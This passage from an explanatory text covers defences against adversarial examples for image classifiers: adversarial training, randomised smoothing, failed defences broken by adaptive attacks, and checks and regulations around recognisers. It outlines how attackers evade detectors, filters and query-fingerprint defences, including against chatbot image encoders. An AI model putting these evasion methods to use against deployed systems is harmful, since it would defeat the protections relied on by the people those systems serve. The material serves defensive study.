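A developer can try to make the recogniser harder to fool, or can design the product so that the recogniser's errors do less harm. Most attempts to strengthen the recogniser have failed under serious attack. The two methods that have best withstood it are training on inputs altered by an attack and averaging the recogniser's outputs over copies of the input with random noise added, which allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Both reduce accuracy or increase computing time, and they protect mainly against small changes.

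### Training on attacked examples

*Adversarial training* puts an attacker inside the training procedure. Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 to choose the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss after the worst allowed change, instead of the loss on unaltered images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

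Developers approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD) because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical training loop for CIFAR-10. For each batch of images, the program starts from a random change within 8/255, takes ten PGD steps of 2/255, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It must run a new attack on every batch because the weights have changed since the last one. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

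Many developers use a variant called TRADES, which separates giving the right answer from giving a stable one:

$$J\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+r)\big).$$

The KL term is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for the original and altered images, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary training. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5.

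*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard ranking of defended networks. It runs AutoAttack on every entry, accepts results from outsiders with better attacks, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The table combines its CIFAR-10 ranking from April 2026, its CIFAR-100 ranking, and the ImageNet list that the project published in May 2026 on PyPI, a public library of Python software. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The last row comes from a separate paper.

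| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best defended | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best defended | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on the project's list | 78.62% | 59.68% |
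| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL, tested by its developers | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The network of Bartoldson and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, and nobody had beaten it in almost two years. It is a large improvement on Madry and colleagues' network, which has 44.04% accuracy under attack, but an attacker with the weights can still make it misclassify about one image in four. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and fall into ten classes, so classifying them is a far easier task than most products face.

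On CIFAR-10, the defended network's clean accuracy is about one point lower than the undefended network's, but this gap understates the loss because the defended network is much larger and learned from 300 million additional synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. ResNet-50 allows a fairer comparison because the design is the same with and without the defence, and its loss is 12.5 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) estimates a loss of about 10% for vision transformers.

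Developers can recover some of the loss by combining networks. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is four points below the leader's, and a product that uses it has to run two networks.

Adversarial training protects less reliably against kinds of changes that were not used in training. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary network classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks from 2019 and 2020 got between 22% and 39% right. Adversarial training does tend to improve average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across many kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. The defences tried on DNA networks lost most of their benefit when the attack changed.

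### How far more computing would help

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps. They took the best network at each level of computing and fitted the curve

$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times(\text{computing})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent this small, ten times as much computing multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, raising it from 60% to 61.4%. Reaching 66% from 60% would take about 14,000 times as much. The experiments covered only about a hundredfold range and used at most one million synthetic images, so this extrapolation is little more than an illustration.

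Bartoldson and colleagues varied the training data much more widely. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula of the form

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however much anyone spends. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. Their own leading network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the gap is a factor of nearly a billion.

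The researchers also tested people on the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people too would score about 90% on the attacked test set. On roughly a tenth of the images, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. One altered horse no longer looked like a horse to people. The study was small, but it undermines the assumption that an attack limited to 8/255 always leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the realistic ceiling is 90% instead of 100%, the leading network's 73.71% is about four fifths of it.

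Attacks on an adversarially trained network are especially likely to change what a picture seems to show. An attacker can mislead an ordinary network with noise that means nothing to a person, but adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such noise, which leaves the attacker few other ways to mislead it.

Results on ImageNet are more encouraging. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained AdvXL, a vision transformer with one billion weights, on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce computing, they did most of the training on pictures shrunk to 84 pixels, with a weak attack of one or two steps, and only the final part on full-size pictures, with three steps. AdvXL used about 12 times the computing of the previous best network and raised robust accuracy from 59.6% to 71.0%. Based on the exponent of Debenedetti and colleagues,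 the expected accuracy would have been about 61%.

The two results don't really contradict each other. AdvXL was trained on about a thousand times as many distinct pictures as earlier ImageNet networks, and in one comparison a larger dataset improved robustness even with the same amount of training. Theories that attribute vulnerability partly to a shortage of data would predict this. The ImageNet budget is also half the CIFAR-10 budget, so fewer altered pictures should lose their original meaning. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, although they tested only a few sizes and AdvXL does not appear on the project's ImageNet list.

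AdvXL learned to match pictures to captions, as CLIP does, so the same method could also make the image encoders in vision-language models, including chatbots, harder to fool. But the attacks on commercial chatbots normally used perturbations of 8/255, twice the size AdvXL was trained to resist, and attacks using the drug packages needed 32/255.

### Guarantees from random noise

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the network's answer for a particular input. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the best-known method for certifying large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

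*Randomised smoothing* turns any classifier $f$ into a new one. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to every pixel value of each copy, runs $f$ on all of them and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer after any change whose L2 norm is below

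$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(z(p_A)-z(p_B)\big),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the values of $z$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a short change only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the copies after the change could also have occurred before it. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even then, after a change of length $r$ the probability of the leading answer is at least

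$$\Phi\big(z(p_A)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and that of the runner-up is at most $\Phi(z(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of length 0.32 could lower the leader from 90% to 74% and raise the runner-up from 10% to 26%. At 0.64 they could tie at 50%, and the guarantee ends. The proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it holds for networks of any size.

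Nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, so the program estimates them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. If each run of the network takes a thousandth of a second, one certificate takes 100 seconds. That's fast enough for checking a photograph in an insurance claim but far too slow for a moving car.

More noise allows a larger radius but also obscures the object, so the network makes more mistakes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a ready-made image generator to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

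An L2 radius of 0.64 is small for a large photograph. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.42/255 reaches that radius, though an ordinary image file cannot record a step that small. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 6.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the same radius covers every change of up to about 2.9/255 per value.

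The certificate also does not cover most of what a physical attacker would do. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is a change with an L2 norm of 1.73, so a sticker on a road sign is far outside the radius. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel, rotating it slightly or changing the light usually falls outside it too, although a person would hardly notice. The radius does not constrain an attacker who can substitute a completely different picture. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

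Other methods calculate limits on a network's output without random samples. One network on the CIFAR-10 ranking has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and the best attack leaves it with 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. No range this narrow is known for the leader, which is listed at 73.71%. However, the proven network gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right.

### Defensive distillation and other defences that failed

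Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to take away the slopes that attackers follow. They trained one network with a softened form of softmax, in which every score $x_j$ is divided by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{x_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{x_k/T}}.$$

They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. They set $T$ back to 1 for use.

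This makes the second network extremely confident. Suppose $T$ is 20 and the network should give the three probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the first worked example of softmax. It then needs scores of 40, 20 and 0. Once $T$ returns to 1, the same scores give the second class a probability of about two in a billion. Small changes to the image barely change that probability, so the slopes almost vanish. Papernot and colleagues found that the slopes shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

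Distillation had flattened the network's probabilities, but small changes to the image still changed the scores from which those probabilities are computed. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could use those scores instead, and their 2017 attack succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, with or without distillation. The original tests had measured only whether one existing attack could find misleading changes, so they could not show that none existed.

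Testers now attack a defence using full knowledge of how it works, which they call an *adaptive attack*. Cryptographers have long made a similar assumption, that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the slopes, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences, although many of the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

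For this reason RobustBench generally accepts only networks that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They make an exception for defences with proven robustness.

Even when these rules are followed, some weaknesses go undetected. MeanSparse, from 2024, is added to networks that have already had adversarial training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, to remove small variations that an attacker could use. A 2021 design added a block based on differential equations. Both appeared more robust than the original network under AutoAttack, but not after the attack was adapted to the defence.

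| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, best CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 network from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, best CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The adapted attack on MeanSparse ran the network unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the awkward step when calculating slopes. The attack on the differential equation block computed input changes on the original network and applied them to the modified one. In all four cases the apparent gain disappeared. The scores in the last column are slightly below the originals, but this doesn't prove that the additions do harm, because the original networks may not have been attacked as strongly.

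Another defence from 2024, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combined predictions from several layers of a network and from copies of the image at several resolutions. A few months later, Jie Zhang, Tramèr, Carlini and a colleague reported that adaptive attacks cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence's random steps and averaging had again hidden the slopes.

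Filters that clean or inspect the input have the same difficulty. Compressing or blurring a picture may remove a change that nobody designed to survive it. But an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the calculation, as the attackers of road signs included printing and viewing angles. If a separate detector looks for altered pictures, the attacker can add its score to the loss,

$$\min_r\; J\big(f(x+r),t\big)+\lambda\,d(x+r),$$

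where $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $d$ is high when the detector is suspicious. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in 2017 with attacks along these lines.

Filters can still be worth having because they might stop people who copy published attacks unchanged. Some chatbots, for example, could pick out an altered picture when asked. A filter's developer should expect the benefit to shrink as attackers learn about it, and should not report its success rate against old attacks as its robustness.

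### Checks around the recogniser

A developer can also limit the consequences of the recogniser's mistakes. This does not change robust accuracy, but it can remove the attacker's profit. In the earlier spam example, a computed attack succeeded 10% of the time and earned the spammer a profit of €85,000 over 10,000 attempts. If a later check stops nine out of ten successful attempts, the success rate falls to 1%. Each attempt then earns €1 on average and costs €1, so the spammer loses the €5,000 spent on preparation.

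Using several sensors helps most if they measure different things. Two cameras with similar networks may fail together, because an attack that fools one can also fool the other. A laser scanner or radar is harder to mislead with a printed pattern, though neither can read the number on a speed limit sign. A car can check the camera's reading of that number against a stored map where the map is up to date. The car's memory of signs already works as a check over time.

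Combining different sensors does not guarantee protection against an attacker who plans for all of them. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape misleads a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and reported success rates above 90% against driving software that combines the two. Using both sensors still helps the defender, because such an object is harder to make than a sticker.

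Confirmation by a person works if that person can check the answer independently of the recogniser. A pharmacist who looks at the box of Roaccutane will not mistake it for a prenatal supplement, even if a chatbot has misidentified it from the altered photograph. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is edible usually cannot tell for themselves, so asking them to confirm the answer adds no protection. A reviewer who sees the label "melanoma" but not the patient is in much the same position, and is even less likely to catch an error if hundreds of correct labels have left them in the habit of approving without checking.

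Query limits mainly hinder attackers who have to learn from the system's answers. A limit of 100 queries a day would hardly slow Square Attack if the system reveals its scores, so hiding the scores helps much more. Neither measure affects transfer attacks.

An operator can also store a fingerprint of every image and block users who send many near-copies. Ryan Feng and colleagues studied several such systems in 2023 and found that attackers could learn how similar two images can be before the system reacts, then send images that differ by more than that. This raised the attackers' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% against some of these defences. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts.

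The last defence is a second check before an action that is hard to undo. A shopping agent could compare the product in the picture with the seller's text and the barcode, and ask the user before spending more than a fixed sum. It also helps to compare any text in the picture, since the attacks on chatbots often failed when the question directed the model to the text. A bank that receives a large payment order by video call can ring back on a number it already has, which would also stop a caller using a cloned voice.

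Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend similar measures for AI agents in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Their ten principles include giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, keeping a way to interrupt it, and having people oversee it. They note that some of the practices behind these principles are much better established than others. The advice is general, and nobody has measured how much it would reduce the harm from altered images.

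### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components or inputs designed to cause a mistake, which the Act calls adversarial examples. Under the same article, developers should consider backups and fail-safe plans against ordinary faults, so robustness in the Act includes checks around the model.

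The Act sets no minimum score, but developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to also describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the system has been tested. Developers can choose the test themselves, at least until technical standards specify one. The Act also asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

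These duties do not apply yet. The *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people at a distance by their faces, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the standards were late.

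Article 15 covers the likely targets of attack rather poorly. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as an ordinary face login. A general chatbot that answers questions about pictures is not automatically high-risk either, although providers of the most capable models have separate duties, including adversarial testing for large-scale dangers. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, and Article 15 affects them only indirectly, when the Commission revises those rules. Of the five systems compared earlier, the Act most clearly covers a commercial genetic test, which has the fewest plausible attackers.

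The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For systems that predict or classify, the main groups are evasion (which covers adversarial examples), poisoning of the training data, and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, it adds attacks through the supply chain and prompts, including instructions hidden in material that the model reads. It discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal proofs as the main defences against evasion, and describes their limitations. The document is voluntary and gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary, but it doesn't set a test that systems must pass.

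The binding cybersecurity rules for medical devices are also mostly about process. Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the devices' software components. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in devices lists evasion among the threats makers should consider. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. These rules probably do not cover a program that only decides which insurance claims to pay, although Finlayson and colleagues found the clearest motive for fraud in that setting.

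United Nations Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers in the EU and many other countries to run a cybersecurity management system and to show that they have assessed and reduced the risks to each vehicle type. Its annex lists many threats, such as forged satellite positioning signals, and measures to address them, but it does not set a minimum accuracy for cameras reading altered road signs.

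None of these laws and guidelines sets a numerical pass mark for robustness to adversarial examples. Regulators and companies do set thresholds for related properties. EU rules require the speed assistants in new cars to show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test with ordinary signs. Google's rules for Android phones reserve the highest security class for fingerprint and face sensors that accept no more than 7% of fakes, such as masks and copied prints.

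A similar figure for adversarial examples would have to specify a norm, a budget and a set of attacks, and would soon be outdated. If a law in June 2024 had required 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, MeanSparse would have been the only network on the ranking to pass, and the adapted attack would later have reduced its accuracy to below 75%. A certified radius would not become outdated in this way, but it would not cover physical changes such as stickers on a sign.
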